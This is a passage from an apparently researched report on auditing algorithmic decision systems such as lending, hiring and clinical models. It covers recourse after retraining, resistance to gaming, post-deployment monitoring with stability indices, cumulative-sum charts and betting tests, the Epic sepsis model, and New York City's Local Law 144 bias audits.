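The researchers simulated five artificial populations and one based on college admissions data, and retrained each model after rejected applicants had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate among those applicants fell by nearly 80% under both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change the symptoms of being qualified than the causes, so the 80% figure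 shows how badly advice can fail and doesn't predict what would happen at a real college or bank.

Even advice that helps people can fail when many follow it. In another of König and colleagues' examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. The model rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, all of whom are unqualified, and they receive advice to get a degree. Under the example's assumptions, the degree makes only about 18% of them qualified, because they started with less ability to work independently. The model can't distinguish them from the earlier graduates. If they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, the qualified share of graduates with GitHub activity falls to about 43%. A company that requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified would then reject all of these graduates, including those who had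 a degree from the start.

König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that improve a person's real qualifications. They prove that such recommendations still work after the model is retrained, under certain assumptions about the unobserved influences on people's records, but the example above violates those assumptions. The guarantee holds in general only if there are no hidden common causes and the model also stops using symptoms such as GitHub activity. Removing those symptoms may make the model much less accurate.

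The advice also requires the organisation to know which features cause the outcome. A lender may know that reducing debt makes repayment easier, but it can only guess whether opening a savings account makes people more reliable or merely attracts people who already are. Even with this partial knowledge, an auditor can run the verification twice, once with every feasible action and once with only those that plausibly lower the risk of default. People who have recourse only in the first run depend on changes that may not help them under a later model.

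### Preventing gaming can remove recourse

An organisation that worries about manipulation wants its model's predictions to be unaffected by changes that people can easily make. In the extreme case, the model would use only features that nobody can alter, so no rejected person could change their prediction.

Cheon and colleagues measured the trade-offs of preventing manipulation in a system that detects automated accounts on Twitter. Responsive predictions are a weakness here because they let operators of fake accounts escape detection. They trained a large pool of regression models and chose the most accurate one under each of four policies.

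| Policy | AUROC | Detections that gaming could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 0.763 | 60.0% |
| Use only unchangeable features | 0.570 | 0% |
| Limit gaming, checked with simplified rules | 0.754 | 57.1% |
| Limit gaming, checked with the full rules | 0.727 | 9.9% |

Dropping all changeable features made the model little better than guessing. Checking candidate models against the full rules removed most of the weakness and lowered AUROC by 0.036, although only 76 of the 901 passed. Checking against the simplified rules was misleading, because it suggested that gaming could reverse none of the chosen model's detections when it could reverse 57.1% of them.

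A lender has a harder problem than Twitter because it wants predictions to respond to some changes and resist others. It could define one action set for honest improvements and another for tricks, and look for a model that responds only to the first. But some actions belong in both sets. An applicant who pays off a card from earnings has become a safer borrower, while one who borrows from a relative to pay it off the day before applying has not. If both produce the same record, no model based on that record can distinguish the two applicants. The lender would have to collect more information, such as several months of balances, which costs money and intrudes further on applicants.

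### Why a "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes"

The action sets in these studies include only limits that apply to everyone, but real people face additional ones. In the version of Give Me Some Credit that Lawless and colleagues used, the rules let any applicant's monthly income rise above 10,000. Someone earning 2,500 a month would therefore count as having recourse even if the model would approve them only at four times that income. Their rules for HELOC count waiting as an action, so an applicant may have recourse only because a missed payment will eventually be more than five years old.

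An applicant's personal circumstances can only reduce the changes they are able to make. If the model rejects every record that anyone in the applicant's position could reach, it also rejects every record that this applicant could reach, so a finding that they cannot change the outcome holds whatever their circumstances. But a finding that they can change it may no longer hold once the auditor learns, for example, that the applicant cares for a sick parent and cannot work longer hours. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify that a model is safe.

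An auditor could make a "yes" more meaningful by interviewing a sample of past applicants before release, including rejected ones, to learn what they can realistically change given their income, their time and the costs they could bear. The interviews would be slow, and people may reasonably not want to tell a lender's auditor about their family or health. A quicker partial remedy is to add limits on time and effort to the action set, such as allowing only changes that take less than a year and raise income by no more than 10%. A "no" under these limits would be more relevant to applicants but easier for the lender to dispute.

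The check can report a fixed prediction for somebody who has recourse if its rules wrongly treat a feature as unchangeable. When stakeholders disagree about a rule, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the check with only the rules that everyone accepts. Any prediction that is still fixed is hard to contest. Cheon and colleagues similarly recommend testing every plausible version of the rules. If a prediction is fixed under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. If it is fixed under only some, the auditor has to resolve the dispute or report that the result depends on which version is used.

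A regulator could already require lenders to run this check on the applicants their model refuses in testing, since researchers have published software for it and it needs only black-box access. The lender would report the shares of "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" answers, overall and for each group, along with the full action set and the model version. The regulator could then ask the lender to justify every feature that causes fixed predictions, but should not let it advertise the "yes" share as the proportion of people who can realistically get a loan. The regulator would also have to decide which fixed predictions are acceptable, because a lender has good reason to refuse some applicants whatever else they change, such as those too young to sign a contract.

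## Monitoring the system after release

The lender needs evidence from live decisions to know whether the audit's findings still hold after release. The audit plan should specify which figures the lender will track, what results will trigger an alarm and who must act on it.

### What to watch

| What to watch | What it can reveal | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of applicant; a broken data feed | At once |
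| Scores and approval rates, by group | A falling impact ratio; a cut-off that no longer suits the applicants | At once |
| Errors, by group | Whether predictions are still accurate, and for whom | When outcomes are known, perhaps a year later for a loan |
| Overrides | Staff who have stopped checking the model, or who correct it more often for one group | Within days |
| Complaints and appeals | Wrong personal data; failures nobody thought to test | Weeks or months later |
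| Changes to the system | New models, cut-offs, data sources or staff instructions that the audit did not cover | Before they take effect, if the lender has to report them |

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, take a similarly broad view, adopting six categories from a report by the US standards agency NIST. These include a system's performance, its surrounding infrastructure and how people use its output. They write that there are no good benchmarks for how people use the output.

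A falling override rate may mean that the model has improved or that loan officers have stopped reading the files. The lender could find out which by repeating the pre-release test with deliberately wrong recommendations. A low number of complaints is also weak evidence that the system makes few errors, because an applicant who is refused a loan rarely knows whether a similar person got one.

### Why a change in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm

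Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when new applicants look different from past ones, but these alarms can mislead. In an example from Cao (2026), *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a model trained on Californian census data predicted incomes in Washington, DC and South Dakota. The average inputs in the two places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate, 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that measured only the size of the input change would have given similar readings for both places.

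Harm can also occur without any change in inputs. Suppose a large local employer starts paying its staff late. Their recorded incomes, debts and job titles stay the same, but more of them miss loan payments.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, trained a simple fraud model on the first month of a dataset of 590,540 online card transactions. Over the next five months, three signals that can be computed without knowing outcomes tracked the model's inputs, scores and confidence. When Solozobov added noise to three of the 52 inputs, the signals registered a change every month. They didn't change when Solozobov instead relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate and left the inputs alone.

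The second result was certain in advance, because signals computed from inputs can't change if the inputs don't. The first is less impressive than it looks, because by the third month of monitoring the noise had barely affected the model's performance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that were right, was 0.146 instead of 0.152. "Detection" also meant differing from the same months without the noise, a comparison no live monitor has. An input alarm is a good reason to check outcomes but does not itself show harm.

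### Stability indices

Lenders usually measure changes in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts people into categories, compares each category's share in the old and new populations, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual alarm level in financial services and notes that such rules have no known error rates.

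If gig workers rise from 10% to 40% of applicants, the index for type of work is 0.54. If they rise from 10% to 20%, it is only 0.08, so a lender that follows the convention would ignore a doubling in the share of the group its model treats worst.

The fixed levels also do not adjust for sample size. With ten score bands, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 when each period has 100 applicants, and about 0.002 when each has 10,000. The index is infinite if a category appears in only one of the two periods. The lender should therefore set its alarm level based on the number of applicants and categories, and merge very small categories beforehand.

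### Cumulative-sum charts

A small, lasting change can be hard to see in any single week. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. To detect a fall, the lender calculates after each week

S = max(0, previous S + μ − k − x).

Here x is the week's figure, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The lender raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h.

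Suppose the lender normally approves 45% of group B applicants, and the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 2 points, as it would with about 600 group B applicants a week. Then k is 1 point and h is 8 points. If the true approval rate falls to 42%, S grows by about 2 points a week and the alarm comes after about five weeks. If the alarm instead required a single week more than three standard deviations below normal, or under 39%, it would take about 15 weeks on average.

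Every such chart eventually gives a false alarm. With these settings and a second chart to detect rises, an unchanged system triggers one about every 168 weeks, if the weekly figures are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Raising h to 10 points lengthens this to about 465 weeks and delays detection of a 3-point fall by only about a week.

The same charts can track accuracy once outcomes are known. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found in experiments that cumulative-sum methods kept the false-alarm rate near the intended 5% when accuracy was constant.

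### Tracking risk with a betting test

Suppose the auditor certified that the lender's approved loans would default at a rate of no more than 10%. The lender can test this claim against live outcomes as follows:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. When a loan matures, multiply the score by 2 if the borrower defaulted and by 8/9 if the borrower repaid.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

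At a default rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The lender can therefore check the result after every loan, as with the betting tests used before release, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

If the true rate is 20%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9), or about 0.044, per loan. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the score takes about 67 matured loans on average to reach the alarm threshold of 20, or about 70 including the usual overshoot.

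Cao writes the general form of the multiplier as 1 + λ(L − τ), where L is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, τ is the certified limit and λ is the size of the bet. As with matched pairs, the best λ depends on the size of the problem. The table shows approximately how many loans it takes to trigger an alarm, ignoring the overshoot.

| True default rate | Multipliers 2 and 8/9 | Multipliers 1.5 and 17/18 | Multipliers 1.2 and 44/45 |
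|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 37 | 77 |
| 20% | 67 | 85 | 160 |
| 15% | 780 | 240 | 360 |
| 12% | Probably never | Probably never | 1,400 |

A lender that doesn't know what rate to expect can run all three tests and raise an alarm when their average score reaches 20. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm takes roughly 90 loans, and the method can still eventually detect a rate of 12%.

The basic test is slow to detect a rise in defaults if the early loans perform well. At a default rate of 5%, the score shrinks to about 0.0004 after 100 loans. If the rate then jumped to 20%, the test would need about 240 more loans to raise the alarm. If the jump came after 1,000 loans instead, it would need about 1,800 more. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 remedies this and turns the test into a kind of cumulative-sum chart.

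Resetting weakens the guarantee, because each reset adds another chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm within m loans is now at most m ÷ A. To limit this to 5% over 500 loans, the lender has to raise the threshold from 20 to 10,000. Detecting a 20% default rate then takes about 210 loans, however long the good period lasted.

An overall test can also miss a problem in one group. The lender described at the start approved 600 applicants from group A and 450 from group B. If the default rate fell to 2.5% in group A and rose to 20% in group B, the overall rate would still be 10%. The lender can run a separate test for each group and multiply the threshold by the number of groups. With ten groups and no resetting, the threshold becomes 200, and each group's test needs about 120 loans instead of 67. That is less than double, but a small group may take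 years to produce 120 loans.

### Telling a change in level from a change in ranking

An alarm from this test shows that too many borrowers are defaulting, but not whether the model still ranks them correctly by risk. If a recession multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, and adjusting the predicted level of default may be enough.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses 1.3 million US mortgages from the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac to test separately whether a model predicts how many loans will have an outcome and which ones. The models predicted early repayment, for example by refinancing, instead of default. In a typical month, about 300 of the 20,000 monitored loans were repaid early. One test compares that number with the model's prediction. The other takes the number as given and checks only whether those 300 loans had high scores.

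Many monitoring teams check a model's AUROC each month, and Xu's results suggest that they often react to noise. Xu simulated months in which the link between scores and early repayment stayed fixed. The simulated AUROC still had 78% of the variance observed in 2004–2015 and 70% of that observed in 2016–2025. The intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but much of the monthly variation probably didn't justify a review of the model.

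Xu then restarted the tests in January 2016 on two models, one retrained every year and one unchanged since 2015. The test of the level raised an alarm for both in January 2018, but the test for a link weaker than a preset limit never raised one. A more sensitive test found that the link had weakened in the unchanged model by April 2018 and strengthened in the retrained one by August 2019. A team acting on these results would have adjusted the level of both models and looked more closely at the unchanged one. Defaults are usually rarer than early repayments, so a lender would need more loans or more time to make the same distinctions.

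### Outcomes that arrive late

The 70 loans in the worked example have to mature first, which may take a year. Suppose the lender makes 30 loans a month and the default rate on new loans jumps to 20%. The lender makes the 70 loans in just over two months but does not learn the last outcome until more than 14 months after the jump. By then it has made about 430 loans at the higher default rate, and about 43 more of them will default than the certified limit allows.

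Each loan should enter the test at the same age and in an order fixed in advance. If the lender instead counted outcomes as they came in, to get results sooner, the earliest would nearly all be defaults, because a borrower can default in the third month but can't finish repaying a one-year loan until the twelfth. The score would then rise sharply even if the loans were sound.

The lender could get a result sooner by counting borrowers who miss two payments in their first three months, if the auditor has used past loans to set a separate limit for that figure. The link between early missed payments and default can also change, so the lender should keep running the slower test too.

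Some tools are meant to work without outcome data. If the average predicted risk of 1,000 new borrowers is 8%, such a tool estimates that 80 will default. The estimate is reliable only if the model is well calibrated, which is one of the things the lender is trying to check. Solozobov warns that these estimates tend to be too optimistic when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that alarms without outcome data can have a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but only under assumptions about the model that are hard to validate.

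Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a second model judges many cases and people check a few. Suppose a benefits agency makes 5,100 decisions in a month. Reviewers check 100 of them, chosen at random, and find 10% wrong. The second model had estimated 7% for the same 100, which was 3 points too low. It estimates that 8% of the 5,000 unchecked decisions are wrong, so adding 3 points gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

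The correction keeps the estimate right on average and preserves the false-alarm guarantee, however bad the second model is. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so alarms come sooner. Zhang and colleagues report faster detection than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications. But the method needs correct answers for some of this month's cases. It suits decisions that an expert can judge now, such as whether an applicant met the rules for a benefit, and is little help to a lender who must wait a year for the correct answers.

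### Spending a limited budget on labels

If each review costs money, the agency also has to decide which decisions to review. Cao compared three strategies on census data, using models trained on California data to predict incomes or long commutes. Under normal conditions, the budget allowed reviews of 0.2% to 1% of cases. One strategy began reviewing intensively when the inputs changed, another relied only on the results of earlier reviews, and a hybrid used both. All three raised alarms only on the basis of reviewed cases, so an input change alone could never cause one.

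For harmful changes that also altered the inputs, the input-triggered strategy was much faster. On the income task, it took about 1,100 to 2,200 cases on average. Across both tasks, the best strategy based on earlier reviews took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, and the differences were largest at the smallest budgets. Part of the delay arises because an agency that reviews every hundredth case can learn nothing from the 99 in between.

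The order reversed when Cao changed the outcomes but left the inputs alone. At the 1% budget on the income task, the strategy based on earlier reviews took about 4,900 cases to raise an alarm and the hybrid about 9,600. The input-triggered strategy had raised no alarm after 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs. It also requested many reviews after harmless changes, including reviews of more than 99% of cases in DC, where the model had become more accurate. An agency that uses input triggers should therefore continue some random reviews and cap the total, although the cap will delay some alarms.

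### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting doesn't help with refused applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again, and it means the 10% default test can't detect when the model starts refusing many people who would have repaid. The remaining borrowers may well default less often, which would lower the evidence score and make the lender appear to be doing better.

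The most direct way to see these errors is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model refuses. Suppose the model rates refused applicants in group B at 50% risk, but their true risk has fallen to 40%. A betting test that multiplies its score by 1.2 for each repayment and by 0.8 for each default would need about 150 random approvals on average to show that the model overestimates the risk, and about 60 of those borrowers would default.

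The lender could then correct the figures in its audit. It refuses 550 of every 1,000 group B applicants. If 60% of those refused would repay, rather than the expected 50%, there are 330 wrongful refusals instead of 275, and the false positive rate is 45% instead of 40%.

Approving refused applicants at random costs the lender money and can hurt borrowers, since a default damages their credit record. Small loans with lenient collection terms would limit both harms. Applicants must be chosen at random, because if loan officers picked promising cases, refused applicants as a whole would look safer than they are. For the same reason, loans that officers approve by overriding the model are useful evidence but cannot replace random approvals.

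A lender can also estimate its rate of wrongful refusals from records of how refused applicants repaid loans they later got elsewhere. Those loans have different terms, however, and the records cover only people whom another lender accepted. A lender with neither random approvals nor outside records should report the rate as unknown.

Medicine has an older version of the problem, called verification bias. A diagnostic test can affect who gets a biopsy, so doctors may never learn whether patients with a reassuring result had the disease. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) describe how acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients and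 the appointments work, those patients stay out of hospital and the model's warnings look like mistakes. A lender's model would look wrong for the same reason if phoning the riskiest borrowers before a payment was due led them to pay on time.

Randomly assigning the follow-up would remove this bias, but hospitals may be unwilling to withhold help. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) identifies conditions under which ordinary records are enough. The monitor must compare predicted and actual risk among people with the same recorded characteristics. Also, either staff must act only on recorded information or any bias in their choices must stay constant. A hospital can't fully verify either condition, so it should at least record who received help and why.

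### The Epic sepsis model

In the best-known monitoring failure, many hospitals used a model without checking it on their own patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital records software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

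Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later studies found similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

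These results don't show whether the model got worse over time or never worked well at these hospitals. If it never worked well, a monitor that compared each month with the first month would have missed the problem. Monitoring should therefore compare live results with the performance claimed before release, as the 10% default test does, and with recent results.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. But the threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many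 cases or get too many alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

This study also had a feedback problem, but in the opposite direction from the one Feng and colleagues describe. It counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order them, which could help make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, although all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

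An Epic spokesperson told the health technology journalist Anuja Vaidya that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models and that its call for local validation matched Epic's own guidance. But according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first generation in August 2025, while 95 were using the new version.

### How many organisations monitor at all

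The best figures also come from US hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses national surveys from 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals using predictive models, the share checking accuracy for all or most of them rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and the share checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after deployment.

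These survey answers are self-reported and show little about how thorough the checks were. Over the same year, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. A hospital that doesn't know who made a model is unlikely to hear promptly when the developer changes it.

Monitoring can also be quite basic where it exists. Ten participants in the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring their AI tools, mostly because the projects were still at an early stage. A fairly common method among the others was to manually review past cases, comparing the tool's results with radiologists' reports. Comparable figures for lenders and employers are hard to find.

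### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm is evidence that something has changed. To find out what, the lender should check the data first, because a renamed field or a switch from monthly to annual income can look like a change in the applicants. If the data are sound, the tests used on the pipeline before release can help locate the cause. The auditor should receive the alarm at the same time as the lender, because the lender has an interest in finding an innocent explanation.

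People keep applying during the investigation, so the plan should include a temporary safeguard. The lender could send all refusals to a loan officer or restore the previous version of the model. Restoring the previous version works well when an update caused the problem, but does little when the applicants or the economy have changed, because the old model would be assessing the same applicants. The fallback may have faults too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, so the lender should test it on recent applications before relying on it.

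A false alarm takes some staff time, but a missed problem can harm many applicants, so it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A high stability index might trigger a review of 100 recent decisions. An evidence score of 20 on the default test might lead the lender to stop automatic approvals until it has an explanation.

Some changes should trigger a new audit even if no alarm has been raised. The lender usually needs to repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect.

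| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model with the same inputs | Error rates by group, subgroup tests, recourse checks |
| New input or data source | The same tests, plus the search for proxies and a review of the action set |
| New cut-off | Approval and error rates for every group, recourse checks |
| New kind of applicant | Stress tests, then a silent run |
| New instructions or screens for staff | The test with deliberately wrong recommendations |

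Frequent updates can leave too few outcomes to test each version separately. A lender that retrains its model every month and makes 30 loans a month will never collect 70 outcomes for any one version. The default test can continue across updates, because its guarantee requires only that each loan have at most a 10% chance of default, whichever version approved it. However, an alarm won't identify the faulty version. A regulator could accept this test now, along with control charts and a log of every change, since the methods are simple and the lender already has most of the data. It should look more closely when an alarm that doesn't use outcomes goes off, but shouldn't treat the absence of such alarms as evidence of safety.

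Repairing the model does not help the people it has already refused. To find them, the lender needs to estimate when the problem began. If it uses a cumulative-sum chart or a betting test with resets, it can reasonably start from the last time the score was at its minimum. For loans, it should use the date it approved them rather than the date they matured. Because the estimate is rough, the lender should go back somewhat further, then run the affected applications through the corrected system.

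Applicants whose result changes should get a new decision and an explanation without having to complain first. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the home they wanted to buy, and a late approval won't make up for that, so the plan should also cover compensation. The lender can do this only if it has kept each applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision, along with the model version, the score, any override and the final result. Keeping these records for years creates a privacy risk, which the lender can reduce by restricting access and setting a deletion date after the slowest outcomes are known.

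## What compulsory bias audits in New York City have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. It requires a simple kind of audit for tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Few employers have published an audit since enforcement began, and readers can learn little from most of the published ones about how a particular employer's tool treats applicants.

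### What the law requires

The law and its 2023 rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), cover software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The rules define "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

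An employer needs an independent audit before it uses a covered tool, and a new one every year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city does not approve auditors.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must post the results on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown and the source of the data. At least ten business days before it uses the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who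 live in the city.

The penalty for violating Local Law 144 is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A poor impact ratio is not a violation. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include a worked example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could keep using this tool after posting the figures.

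### What researchers found on employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for audits and notices by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking company websites and job pages as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with only 11 posting both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

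A missing report does not prove a violation, because the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is not covered, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a longer search for audit reports, which took hundreds of hours over about 18 months. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year.

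The two studies appear to disagree about the results of the audits, partly because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual impact ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.80. (They also report that 96% were above 0.80, which does not match that count.) Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

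The 53% figure also doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate. Each ratio compares a group with whichever group did best, so the lowest ratio tends to fall by chance as the number of groups rises. If a tool gave everyone the same 50% chance of selection and the audit covered 14 groups of 100 applicants, the highest and lowest selection rates would typically differ by about 17 percentage points, giving a ratio of about 0.71. The rules do not require confidence intervals, so readers have to calculate them from the published counts.

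Narrow scope and weak enforcement could each explain why so few audits have appeared. The audits also have thin content, which would remain a problem even if every employer complied.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit if it gives its software's score more weight than anything else, but an employer using the same software does not if it gives slightly more weight to an interview. Outsiders can't see these weights, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is not covered.

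Employers seem to use this discretion often. Of the 26 that replied to questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. The research institute Data & Society had warned about this problem before the rules were final. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that a draft defined the tools too narrowly.

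Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that combines applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output. This would cover more tools and make violations easier to prove. It would also remove an incentive in the current law for employers to rely less on software.

### Weak enforcement

An employer with a low impact ratio has a reason not to publish it, because the ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit could cost much more than the penalty for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.80. If so, the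 published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

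The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these audits, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. According to the same account, the department's website did not explain how to file this kind of complaint, and its records often lacked the nature of a complaint or its outcome. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Because the complaint process was so poor, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

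The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department has not confirmed them. The sample was favourable because researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. Neither count covers employers that published nothing, whose violations may be more serious.

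DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office during the review. Both could have helped, since a reviewer needs some statistical knowledge to spot unsuitable data or a miscalculated ratio.

In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to improve its handling of complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might review some. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants often cannot tell that a covered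 tool has screened them, and so have no reason to complain.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt write that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports a position between the two. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint first, but it sets out no specific power to inspect employers' tools.

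The department's approach may have begun to change in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and the department has a new research and analytics division. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech in autumn 2026, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A city council bill from May would create an AI oversight office within the department, with its own online complaint portal (Hoodline, 2026).

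More staff would also let the department find out whether the law's scope or its enforcement is the main reason for the missing audits. It could ask a random sample of employers that have published no audit what software they use and how much weight they give it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena power, which could help if employers refused to answer. Stronger enforcement would be the right remedy if most of the sample used covered tools, but the city would need to change the rules if most used tools just outside the definition.

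### What the audits leave out

A fully compliant audit covers only a small part of what this report has described.

| Component | What Local Law 144 requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline probing | A statement of where the audit's data came from | Tests of the target, labels, proxy features, actual cut-off and staff overrides |
| Subgroup stress tests | Rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | Age, disability and other traits; margins of error; changes in the applicant population |
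| Recourse certification | Nothing, although candidates must learn which characteristics the tool assesses | Whether a rejected candidate could change the result |
| Monitoring | A new audit every year | Recent data; alarms; a new audit after the tool changes |

The required calculations also have weaknesses. Employers rarely use the median score as their cut-off. If the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, and 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, the published ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it will invite about 11.8% of group A and 8.2% of group B, a ratio of 0.70.

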